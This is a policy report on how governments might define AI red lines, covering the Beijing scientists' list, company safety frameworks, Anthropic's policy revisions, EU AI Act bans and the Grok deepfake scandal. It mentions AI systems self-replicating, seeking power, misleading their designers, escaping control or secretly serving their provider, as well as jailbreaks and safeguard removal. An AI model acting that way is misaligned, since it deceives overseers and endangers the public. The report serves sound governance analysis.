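# Government red lines for severe AI harms: how to define them, attach liability and keep them between rival states

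## What a government red line for AI is

A government red line for AI is a legal limit that a company may not cross, however large the expected benefit. It prohibits a specific use of AI, capability, system behaviour or outcome. Examples would be a ban on giving an AI system authority to launch nuclear weapons, or on releasing a system that helps people build biological weapons. The European Union already bans a short list of uses, including social scoring.

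Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and frontier developers, the companies that train them. Laws usually identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them. Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule is a test fixed in advance that leaves little to judge afterwards, like a speed limit. With a standard, such as "reasonable care", a court or regulator decides after the event what it required in that case. People who call for red lines generally want rules, but the red lines they write are often standards.

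Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, run the campaign behind the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. They define red lines as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, explains that a ban on a use, such as mass surveillance, restricts the people who deploy the software, though the software may still be capable of it. A ban on a behaviour restricts how the model is designed, so the developer has to build one that refuses to help with a bioweapon even when a user works hard to trick it.

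### Thresholds, published plans and liability

People confuse red lines with three other instruments. One example that shows how they differ is a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses almost exactly that description for a capability threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which defines the threshold as a "prespecified level of AI capability" at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. Reaching the threshold does not cause a permanent halt. The company may release the model once it has added filters against misuse, improved protection against theft of the model, and checked that the next threshold is still some way off.

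Under a duty to publish a plan, like those California and New York have adopted, the company has to describe how it assesses and manages such a risk. Publication alone leaves the company to decide how much risk is too much. Under liability, the company may release the model, but it pays damages if someone uses it to hurt people and a court holds the company responsible. Under a red line, the company may not release a model that gives this help, even if the same model might make medical discoveries.

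Campaigners sometimes blur the difference between a red line and a conditional halt. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites company policies as places where red lines on AI behaviour have begun to operate, and quotes OpenAI's promise to halt development of models with critical cyber-attack abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI decides when that condition is met. A red line can also be based on a capability measurement, but a company that reaches it cannot continue by adding safeguards.

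### Where the idea came from

Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). They included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The group's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes five red lines. No AI system should be able to copy or upgrade itself without explicit human approval and help, or to carry out on its own a cyberattack that causes serious financial losses. No system should take actions to unduly increase its power, or substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its likelihood or capability of crossing the other four lines.

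The scientists also proposed that governments register models and training runs above a certain size or ability. Developers would have to show that their systems will not cross the lines, and access to world markets would depend on an international audit of each country's domestic rules. On the second day they took the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). That account comes from FAR.AI, the research organisation whose project hosted the meeting, and a host's report of a friendly meeting is weak evidence about Chinese policy.

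Words like "unduly" and "substantially" turn parts of the Beijing list into standards. *AI governance through global red lines* discusses the power-seeking line as a hard case, where it is unclear whether a persuasive answer or a request for more computing power to finish a harmless task would count. Self-replication looks easier to define because it involves identifiable actions.

Two months after Beijing, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu, made promises at the AI Seoul Summit. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework, a plan for assessing and reducing severe risks from its models. Each also promised to name the thresholds at which such risks become "intolerable" unless the company mitigates them. "In the extreme",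 a company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below its threshold.

That last promise comes close to a red line. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate", and may let its approach "evolve" if it explains the change publicly. Governments took on a smaller task at the same summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks.

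The journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. Its signatories ask governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, and to have it operating with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed at launch, according to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), and more than 300 people and 90 organisations have now signed. They include former presidents of Ireland and Colombia, Hinton and Bengio, and several Nobel laureates in economics. Some senior staff of the companies that the red lines would bind also signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. Their employers are not listed among the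 signatory organisations, but Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) is.

The campaign endorses no specific red line. It offers examples, including nuclear command, child safety and self-replicating systems, and leaves the definitions to "scientific-diplomatic dialogues". This makes the Call easy to sign. But most of the work of setting red lines is deciding where they run, and the signatories have agreed only that there should be some.

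With less than a month of 2026 left, governments have reached no such agreement. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The same week President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking states to develop a framework for managing AI risks, now within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

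### Limits that companies write for themselves

For now, most of the limits in force on frontier models are the companies' own. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and note that most risk management remains voluntary. The obvious objection is that companies can rewrite these limits. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), backed by civil society groups including CeSIA and The Future Society, objects that "the companies set, measure, and judge their own limits".

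Anthropic's policy is the best-documented case, partly because the company keeps its old versions online. In version 2.2, in force from May 2025, Anthropic committed that if a model in training reached the abilities of one that already needed a higher level of security, called ASL-3, and the company did not yet have that security in place, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". But in a footnote, it reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The board could also change the whole policy on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy, after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

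The board did change it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its promise to delay now depends on competitors and covers models able to compress two years of recent AI progress into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is ahead of everyone else, it will hold back until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level are being careful, it will match their caution. Neither promise applies if a rival is level with Anthropic and careless, although Anthropic says it will at least maintain its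 existing protections against chemical and biological misuse.

Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons in a post published the same day. The thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high either, and slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had appeared. Politics had turned against regulation. The security needed at higher levels might also be more than any single company could provide. The new policy adds a collective-action argument that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace. Anthropic wrote there that this situation "has not yet arisen" and that it wanted to prepare for it.

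Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments by making the change. In the company's defence, Anthropic had warned in a footnote to the old policy that rivals' conduct could loosen the promise. It also credits that policy with pushing it to build better filters against weapons-related content, and says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. A later revision makes clear that Anthropic can still pause whenever it sees fit, but doesn't commit it to pausing, and nobody outside the company had a vote on the change.

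The collective-action problem that Anthropic cites is an argument for a government limit, because a law can bind every developer in a jurisdiction at once. Anthropic itself concludes that third-party governance of all relevant developers is probably the best route. But the ambiguous thresholds it also cites would be a problem for a law too, since a regulator would have to rely on the same immature tests.

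### Other answers to severe harm

Voluntary commitments still have an advantage over laws, because companies can adopt them in weeks and quickly correct them when a test turns out to measure the wrong thing. But they fail when keeping them becomes expensive, which is when the public most needs companies to keep them.

Mandatory disclosure suits a government that does not yet know where to draw a line. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Requiring companies to publish their plans and test results gives officials evidence without committing them to a numerical threshold. It does little to stop a company that discloses a serious risk and goes ahead anyway.

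The case for relying on liability alone is stronger than advocates of red lines tend to allow. The state does not have to predict anything. The developer, who knows most about the model, bears the cost of the harm and so looks for the cheapest way to avoid it, and useful products stay on the market. For harms that money can repair, caused by companies that can pay, this may well work better than a prohibition. *AI governance through global red lines* objects that liability cannot deter behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of human control. That is probably too strong, since the fear of ruinous damages should make a company somewhat more careful about everything. But a company cannot lose more than it owns, so damages of a hundred times its assets deter it no more than damages that would just bankrupt it. Liability would also fail if a catastrophe left no working court to sue in.

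Absolute bans on building a whole class of system are at the other end. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, is among the Call's signatories. Such a ban avoids the argument over what "substantially" means, but it also gives up all the good the forbidden systems might have done. A red line can come close to such a ban in practice. The OECD essay would require developers to prove in advance that their systems will not cross a line, and concedes that for many current language models they "probably" cannot. Taken literally, that would keep many existing products off the market. The essay accepts this and draws a comparison with nuclear power, where an operator must demonstrate a tiny probability of failure before starting the plant, even if it does not yet know how to build one that safe. A drafter who does not want that result has to specify how much proof is enough.

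Red lines make most sense, then, for harms that nobody can undo and that one careless company could cause alone. Someone drafting one has to:

1. choose the harm, and decide whether the ban attaches to a use, a capability, a behaviour or an outcome;
2. word the ban so that a company can tell beforehand whether it is about to break it;
3. set the numbers, such as how much computation or how much damage counts;
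4. check the line against the evidence and provide for revising it;
5. decide what proves a breach, and who has to prove it;
6. give some authority the power to stop the company, and set the penalties;
7. assign liability for harm that happens anyway;
8. settle whether the limit binds the government's own agencies;
9. find a way for rival states to keep the same limit and check on each other.

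## Choosing the harm and what the prohibition applies to

Ordinary law can deal with most of the harm that AI does. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, the customer can complain, sue or switch to another product, and the company can fix the fault. An absolute ban also rules out any good the banned thing might have done, so drafters must identify the few harms that justify one. Proposals for red lines repeatedly use four tests: how severe the harm is, whether anyone could reverse it, whether a ban could be clear, and whether almost everybody already finds the harm unacceptable.

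### Testing the candidates

A severity threshold alone excludes few AI risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks in late 2025, over three rounds in which the experts saw each other's anonymous reasoning. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm on the scale of global democratic collapse. Assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. The figure was 21% for weapons and cyberattacks and 18% for the concentration of power. These figures are expert opinion, and Saeri, Graham and colleagues warn that the severity scale may not treat different harms equally, since permanent authoritarian rule might belong nearer to 100 million deaths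 than to one million.

The experts estimated that, even if everyone took sensible precautions, environmental harm would have a 12% chance of becoming catastrophic, and inequality and unemployment an 11% chance. But nobody could write a red line against unemployment, because no single act by a company causes it. For a red line to work, the harm has to be severe and come from something a law can forbid a company to do.

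Reversibility is a more selective criterion. A welfare office can reinstate a payment that an algorithm wrongly stopped, but nobody can recall a released engineered virus, or a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) once people have downloaded them. Some harms are only partly reversible. A court can order the police to delete a surveillance file, but it can't give people back the chance to attend a protest they avoided because of that file.

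*AI red lines*, a World Economic Forum article with contributions from the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight other members of a Forum council, calls for the forbidden behaviour to be well defined and measurable, obviously unacceptable, and unacceptable everywhere. It acknowledges that several of its own examples do not meet all of these criteria. Countries disagree, for example, about what counts as defamation and which groups the law should protect from discrimination.

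Bans on harms to individual rights are fairly clear and, at least on paper, have fairly broad support. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* notes that all 193 UNESCO member states adopted a recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance. Some of those states run large surveillance programmes themselves. *Drawing the Line* (2026), a statement by the human rights group Global Partners Digital, claims broad agreement on several bans, including one on predictive policing. Agreement on that ban is doubtful, since police forces in several democracies use predictive policing.

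A more useful test in the same statement is whether the harm comes from the system's purpose, so that no safeguard could remove it. Greater accuracy makes a medical AI safer, but it only makes a social scoring system better at social scoring. The test gives a reason to ban some violations of rights that would never kill a million people.

Harms to the structures of society are severe and may be permanent, but they are hard to define. A company that slowly gains power over an economy may never commit a single act a prosecutor could charge. Election manipulation is a better candidate for a red line, because particular people carry it out at a particular time.

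Threats to national security qualify most easily for a red line. An attack with a biological weapon could kill enormous numbers of people, and states agreed decades ago to ban such weapons. But the prohibited conduct is harder to define than it looks. The Forum's contributors concede that "advising on weapons of mass destruction" is difficult to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on what the user intends and already knows.

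### Two lists of unacceptable risks

On 4 December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries met behind closed doors in London to name AI risks that nobody should ever permit. They came from governments, national AI safety institutes, universities, campaign groups and frontier AI companies. The occasion was the Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and the rule of law, and The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* sorts their answers into seven domains:

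- manipulation of whole populations, psychological exploitation and risks to children;
- AI systems that escape human control;
- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- AI-driven cyberattacks;
- AI in sole charge of critical infrastructure, such as power grids;
- weapons that pick and attack human targets by themselves, and AI that escalates a military conflict;
- violations of human rights and of fair legal process.

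An annex lists children's safety separately, bringing the total to eight. The specific red lines the organisers report under each heading had "notable support" in the discussion groups, but not full consensus.

The Global Call's organisers say that six domains surfaced "independently" at every one of their workshops, including the Athens session: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. But the same campaign convened the workshops, and people who oppose red lines probably had less reason to attend.

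The shorter list leaves out critical infrastructure and human rights, although the campaign still covers attacks on infrastructure under cyber capabilities. The human rights domain included political surveillance and criminal sentences decided by AI. Although that domain is gone, the campaign still gives mass surveillance as an example.

That omission is odd, because legislators have done more about rights than about almost anything else on either list. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that eight of the European Union's bans, including those on scraping facial images and on inferring political opinions from biometric data, fit under none of the six headings. The reason for the gap may be diplomatic, since participants at Athens thought that the presence of non-democratic states would limit what any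 international line based on human rights could achieve. A national legislature does not have to accept that limit, though someone negotiating a treaty with those states may have to.

### Should the limit be absolute?

The alternative to an absolute limit is to let a regulator weigh the benefits and risks of each system. The regulator will sometimes decide wrongly, and can learn from the mistake if the harm is reversible, but even one mistake may be too many if the harm is irreversible. Arms control offers a precedent for absolute limits. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) observes that the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines treat some risks as categorically intolerable and prohibit them instead of managing them.

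Weighing also exposes regulators to pressure. At Athens, participants expected governments and companies to plead national security, and to argue that superficial human oversight is enough because their side has to win the AI race. They also expected companies to lobby and to threaten to withdraw their services. A regulator with discretion has to answer these arguments every time, usually from people with more money and better information. Under a flat ban, the regulator can reply that the law leaves no room for negotiation.

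Supporters also say that absolute limits are easier to monitor, since an inspector only has to check whether somebody has crossed the line. A former researcher at a frontier AI company, interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Absolute bans may be simpler to check if somebody is responsible for checking them, but existing laws often don't provide for this. Of the 39 absolute bans that Schwab and colleagues catalogued, 27 name no way of detecting a breach, a much higher share than among conditional bans. Absolute bans tend to appear in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints, ordinary policing or damage to reputations, while conditional bans usually belong to regulatory systems that already have supervisors.

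The main objection to absolute limits is that they sacrifice benefits. A regulator who weighs benefits against expected harm allows a system's release whenever its benefit B is greater than p × H, where p is the chance that it causes a catastrophe and H is the size of the catastrophe. A red line forbids the release even then. Suppose that a biology model would save 20,000 lives through better drugs, but has a 1% chance of helping someone to kill a million people. The expected loss is 10,000 lives, so banning the model would lead to 10,000 more deaths in expectation. One interviewed researcher made the general point that "setting red lines too early could handicap beneficial development".

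This calculation depends on p, which nobody knows. At 0.1% the expected loss is 1,000 lives and the ban looks foolish, but at 10% it is 100,000 and the ban looks obviously right. Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts on modelling AI risk, report no consensus even on which methods are the best available. Engineers can specify in advance how a reactor might fail, but not how a general-purpose model might. The company that supplies the estimate also tends to make money from the release. A regulator who wrongly holds a model back can release it next year, though the lives it would have saved in the meantime are lost, whereas a model wrongly released may be impossible to withdraw.

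This is a good reply only for harms where the plausible losses far exceed the benefits and nobody could repair them. A drafter who writes an absolute limit also weighs harms against benefits, but does it once for a whole class of cases. The class therefore has to be narrow enough that exceptions worth making are rare.

Another objection is that red lines threaten civil liberties. Participants at Athens worried that broad prohibitions on children's use of AI could restrict their access to information and their freedom of expression. Some of the red lines they discussed have a similar problem. One would stop AI systems from generating any formula, molecular structure or protein sequence that "could be used" to make a chemical or biological agent. Taken literally, that would cover much of the chemistry taught at universities. Enforcement can also be intrusive, because companies have to read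 what their users write to catch illegal requests.

Global Partners Digital replies that human rights law already restricts practices that a state or company cannot show to be lawful, necessary and proportionate, and that red lines only apply the same logic to AI. But proportionality is judged case by case, so this argument supports an absolute ban only where a practice would fail the test in practically every case, as scoring citizens for political loyalty would. The ban itself must also pass the test. A government that barred everyone under 18 from chatbots, for example, would need to show that no milder measure could protect them. The civil-liberties objection therefore applies mostly to broad bans, because a narrow ban can be absolute without restricting anyone's freedom much.

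### Use, capability, behaviour or outcome

After choosing a harm, the drafter can ban a use, a capability, a behaviour or an outcome. If a model can write malicious software, for example, a use ban forbids people to use the model to attack a hospital. A capability ban forbids the developer to release the model, whatever its safeguards. A behaviour ban allows the release but requires the developer to make the model refuse to write the software. An outcome ban forbids anyone to shut down the hospital by any means.

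Campaigners often conflate capability with behaviour. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, for example, describes behaviours as "what the AI systems can do". But a model with good safeguards can have a dangerous ability and not show it unless someone bypasses the safeguards.

| The ban attaches to | Whom it binds | When an authority can enforce it | How people evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A use | The person or organisation using the system | Usually after the misuse | Disguising the purpose, or operating from another country |
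| A capability | The developer | Before release, through testing | Testing half-heartedly, or adding the ability after release through further training or new tools |
| A behaviour | The developer, and anyone who changes the system's instructions | Before release through testing, and afterwards through monitoring | Tricking the system with clever prompts, or removing the safeguards from a downloadable model |
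| An outcome | Whoever caused the harm | Only after the harm | Disputing the cause, or spreading the harm over many small incidents |

Bans on particular uses are the most familiar kind, and they leave everybody else free to use the technology. They are weak against misuse on a large scale. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, imagines AI agents that commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. If the law deals only with uses, the police have to pursue each fraud separately, while the model's developer has little or no duty to prevent the next one. Lawmakers can try to prevent misuse by making every business that uses AI assess the risks first, but this creates paperwork across the whole economy. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave the main responsibility for almost every risk to the companies that build general-purpose models,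 along with governments and standards bodies, and rated users and the public as the most exposed.

Rules about models are hard to keep current. Ball notes that developers now change their models almost every week, and that a threshold meant for today's most advanced systems will soon cover ordinary ones. He proposes regulating the company instead, including its internal models and safety practices. This suggests that a capability ban should put the duty on the developer for every model it builds or updates, because a ban that names a particular model or a single test date will be out of date within months.

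Governments have so far mostly banned uses of AI, rather than capabilities or outcomes. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own, including the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. They searched official texts up to 30 July 2026, used AI to help extract the provisions, and asked outside experts to check the results. The 101 legal and policy documents they collected, which include non-binding guidance and bills that have not passed, contained 127 prohibitions. Of these, 90 concerned a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. Their scheme has no separate category for behaviour. About half of the use bans are legally binding, compared with a fifth of the capability bans.

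The international debate concentrates instead on dangerous capabilities and on requiring developers to prove before release that their models lack them. Yet the researchers found only one prohibition on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none on offensive cyber capabilities. None of the prohibitions in their data takes effect at a set capability threshold. They conclude that negotiators would struggle to find national practice to build on for the most severe harms. One of the researchers works for The Future Society, which helps to run the Global Call, and the finding is more believable because it is inconvenient for that campaign.

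The study probably overstates the gap. It leaves out the United States and China, and it excludes defence and national security law, which may include some weapons bans. A country that hosts no frontier developer also has little control over what models can do, but a lot over how people use them within its borders. It may prefer use bans more because of the powers it has than because it thinks they work best.

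Even governments worried about the same harm apply their rules to different things. On loss of control, ethics guidelines in the United Arab Emirates say that AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people. New South Wales asks for limits on self-replication and a real-time kill switch, while India's guidelines call for a human to approve critical actions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models commits developers not to proceed in certain circumstances. A company could satisfy one of these rules and fail another, and they share no trigger that a treaty could simply adopt.

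### Three harms taken through both choices

**Political surveillance.** This harm qualifies more because of its purpose than its death toll, since better engineering would only make the surveillance more effective. The red line should apply to the use. A capability ban would shut down a large part of the industry, because recognising faces, summarising posts and linking records are ordinary abilities with many harmless applications. A behaviour ban would help a little, because a developer can build an AI agent that refuses to track a named activist. But if a client asks the agent to match faces in a batch of camera footage, the client knows the purpose and the agent cannot tell it from the footage.

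The version discussed at Athens would forbid anyone from using AI to monitor, profile or target people for their political beliefs, associations or lawful expression. It expressly covers repurposing public surveillance systems. Without that clause, a city could install cameras to manage traffic and later use them to track demonstrators. The easiest remaining way to evade the ban is to describe the surveillance as a public safety measure, so drafters should also require operators to record who searched for whom and why. Governments are the most likely offenders, and a ban that binds only software suppliers would not cover an agency that builds its own.

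**Covert election manipulation.** A government that wins by manipulation may go on to change the rules that would let voters remove it, so the harm can be severe and lasting. The main difficulty is clarity. Participants at Athens found it significantly challenging to define "material" manipulation and to prove that an AI system caused a psychological effect, which varies between people and often appears late. A ban on the outcome would therefore be close to useless, because a prosecutor would have to show that the system changed how people voted.

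Some participants wanted to keep systems with "superhuman persuasion" off the market, which comes close to a capability ban. But the skill that changes votes could also persuade people to stop smoking, and nobody has settled how much is too much. Concealment is a better place to draw the line. The Athens discussions singled out "secret loyalty", where a system covertly serves its provider or operator instead of the person using it. A drafter could therefore ban a behaviour by prohibiting AI systems from trying to influence a vote while hiding that they are AI or whom they work for. This binds the developer, who has to make the system refuse, and the operator, who writes its instructions. Auditors can test the system before release by telling it to pose as a hundred local voters and seeing whether it obeys.

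A campaign could still get round the ban by having its staff post the AI's messages from their own accounts, which is a reason to keep a use ban alongside it. A 2026 resolution of Brazil's electoral court is a rule of this kind, since it applies to whoever distributes synthetic campaign material and not to the developer of the model that produced it. Neither ban would cover open persuasion, however powerful it became, so both will seem too weak to anyone who thinks the power itself is the danger.

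Severity, irreversibility and international agreement all favour a red line against AI help with biological weapons. Most governments already ban this use, but a criminal penalty will not reliably deter someone prepared to kill thousands of people, and a ban on the outcome takes effect only after the outbreak. That leaves a ban on either the model's behaviour or its capability.

Participants at Athens favoured a behaviour ban, which would require AI systems to refuse to help people make biological weapons. This would be the better rule if refusals were reliable, because the same model could still help people develop vaccines. But users keep finding prompts that get past refusals, and anyone who can download a model's weights can remove its safeguards, often with little computing power. Since one failure could be enough to cause severe harm, the prohibition should apply to the model's capability.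 Under this rule, a developer may not put a model on general release if, without its safeguards, it would substantially help a novice make a biological weapon.

The drafter then has to say how to measure "substantially". The most direct method is an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Schwab and colleagues found this kind of test in only two of their 101 documents, the European Union's code of practice and the UK AI Security Institute's description of its own evaluations. A developer could evade the ban by testing an early version and later adding training or tools that make the model better at biology, so the duty to test has to cover each improved version. A drafter could reduce the loss to medical researchers by letting approved laboratories use the model on the developer's own servers, while keeping the ban on general release absolute.

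## Wording a prohibition, with the European Union's bans as the example

After choosing the harm, a drafter has to decide how much of the ban to settle in advance and how much to leave to a court or regulator. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that rules, which settle more in advance, cost more to write, while standards, which leave more for later, cost more to follow and apply. Before officials can set a speed limit, for example, they have to study roads and accidents. They can write "drive with reasonable care" in an afternoon, but every driver then has to guess what a judge would consider careful, and every judge has to work it out again.

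Whether a rule or a standard takes less effort overall depends largely on how often people will use the law. Suppose that settling the details in advance takes extra effort D, and saves effort s each time somebody applies the law, whether a driver planning a journey or a judge deciding a case. Over n applications, the rule is worthwhile if n × s is greater than D. That favours rules for common situations that resemble one another, and standards for rare and varied ones. Rules also tend to change behaviour more, because people can easily find out what a rule requires before acting.

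Rules give the wrong result in some cases. A speed limit of 50 km/h penalises a driver who safely exceeds it on an empty road, and it allows 49 km/h in thick fog. Kaplow attributes this problem to a rule's simplicity and treats it separately from the question of timing. A longer rule with a lower limit for fog would give fewer wrong results, but it would be harder to write and to learn.

Severe harms from AI are rare, but this arithmetic depends on how often developers make decisions that could cause them, and developers release or update models all the time. A standard also gets much of its content from the first court cases, which would come too late to prevent a first harm such as an epidemic. Both points favour a rule, provided that officials know what to forbid. Often they don't, because nobody has yet seen how the harm would come about, and a badly aimed rule forbids the wrong thing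 every time somebody applies it. In that case, a standard that an authority applies before release is better, because the developer gets an answer while the harm is still avoidable.

### The bans in Article 5

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act mixes both kinds of wording. It binds providers, who develop AI systems and supply them under their own name, and deployers, who use them professionally. Eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and two more since 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that:

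- manipulate people, through subliminal or deceptive techniques, into decisions that cause significant harm;
- exploit someone's age, disability or social or economic situation to the same effect;
- score people on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, with certain unfair results;
- predict that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits;
- build facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV;
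- infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- use biometric data to deduce a person's race, politics, religion, union membership or sexual orientation;
- identify people remotely in public places in real time for the police, with exceptions;
- make realistic intimate or sexual material of an identifiable person without consent;
- make child sexual abuse material.

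The European Commission, the EU's executive, published guidelines on the original eight bans two days after the bans took effect. The guidelines are more than a hundred pages long and do not bind the courts. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) organised its summary around questions its clients often asked, which suggests companies could not tell from the Act alone what it forbids. The firm also notes that the Act's general exceptions, including the one for national security, apply to these bans.

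The ban on manipulation consists almost entirely of standards. The technique must be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. It must have the objective or effect of "materially distorting" behaviour by "appreciably" impairing a person's ability to make an informed decision. The person must take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and it must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm". The words "or effect" mean a regulator need not prove intent, and "reasonably likely" allows it to act before anyone is harmed.

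"Subliminal" comes closest to a rule. The European Audiovisual Observatory describes an example from the guidelines, in which images or text flash during a video too quickly for the conscious mind to register. For "significant harm", the guidelines name physical, psychological and financial harm, and list factors such as severity, reversibility and the vulnerability of the people affected. A company can learn from this what a regulator will consider, but not where the limit is. For example, if a companion chatbot pretends to be heartbroken whenever a lonely user tries to cancel, neither the Act nor the guidelines specify how much the user has to lose before the harm is significant.

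Some of the conditions in the ban on social scoring resemble rules. The system must evaluate people over time, using their social behaviour or their known or predicted personal characteristics. The score must then lead to bad treatment, either in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or in a way that is "unjustified or disproportionate" to the behaviour.

The ban's scope depends heavily on the word "unrelated", which the guidelines explain mostly through examples. A life insurer that sets premiums using a customer's spending data from a bank may break the ban, while a lender that assesses income and debts to decide on a loan ordinarily does not. The phrase "unjustified or disproportionate" is a pure standard, and it makes the ban less absolute because it puts the weighing of harms and benefits into the definition. A company never has to ask for an exemption, because it can argue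 that its scoring is proportionate and therefore not prohibited social scoring.

**Real-time biometric identification.** The ban on police use is the most precise of the three. It covers the use of systems that identify people at a distance, without their active involvement, in publicly accessible places, but companies may still sell these systems. Police may use them where "strictly necessary" for three purposes: searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people; preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; and finding suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

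The four-year minimum and the list of crimes are rules. "Strictly necessary" and a "genuine and foreseeable" terrorist threat are standards, but the Act requires a judge or independent authority to apply them beforehand. In an emergency the police may start without permission if they ask for it within 24 hours, but if they are refused they must stop and delete the data. A country must also pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions. Requiring approval beforehand is a good model for standards in a red line, because somebody independent decides what the words require before the harm happens.

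The guidelines still had to explain "real-time". They treat a delay as significant, and identification as no longer real-time, at least once the person has probably left the place where they were filmed. Police who wait until the evening to analyse footage of a demonstration therefore fall outside this ban, even though the delay makes little difference to a protester who worries about being identified. Other parts of the Act do restrict such analysis.

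### The Grok scandal

None of these eight bans covered what happened on X, Elon Musk's social network, in late 2025 and early 2026. Users found that Grok, the site's chatbot, would alter photographs of real people to show them undressed. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes pictures of children undressed, in sexualised positions and sometimes suffering physical harm. She cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, for a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

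The company was slow to fix it. Jaruszewski's *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* (2026) reported that on 7 January Grok was still making sexualised images of famous women and of minors. X then announced changes, but Politico reported that they did not apply to people using Grok's built-in assistant, according to BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026). In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) adds that guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating openly.

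Europe's existing Digital Services Act should have helped, because it requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that X had filed three annual risk reports without assessing Grok, and that one had classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". She asks whether Europe needs new bans or should enforce the rules it has. The case for enforcement is strong for Grok. But the Act regulates platforms and search engines, so it may miss a stand-alone website whose only function is to digitally undress people, as Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* points out. Euronews (2026) quotes Michael McNamara, one of the two members who steered the amendment through the European Parliament, on this "lacuna in the law".

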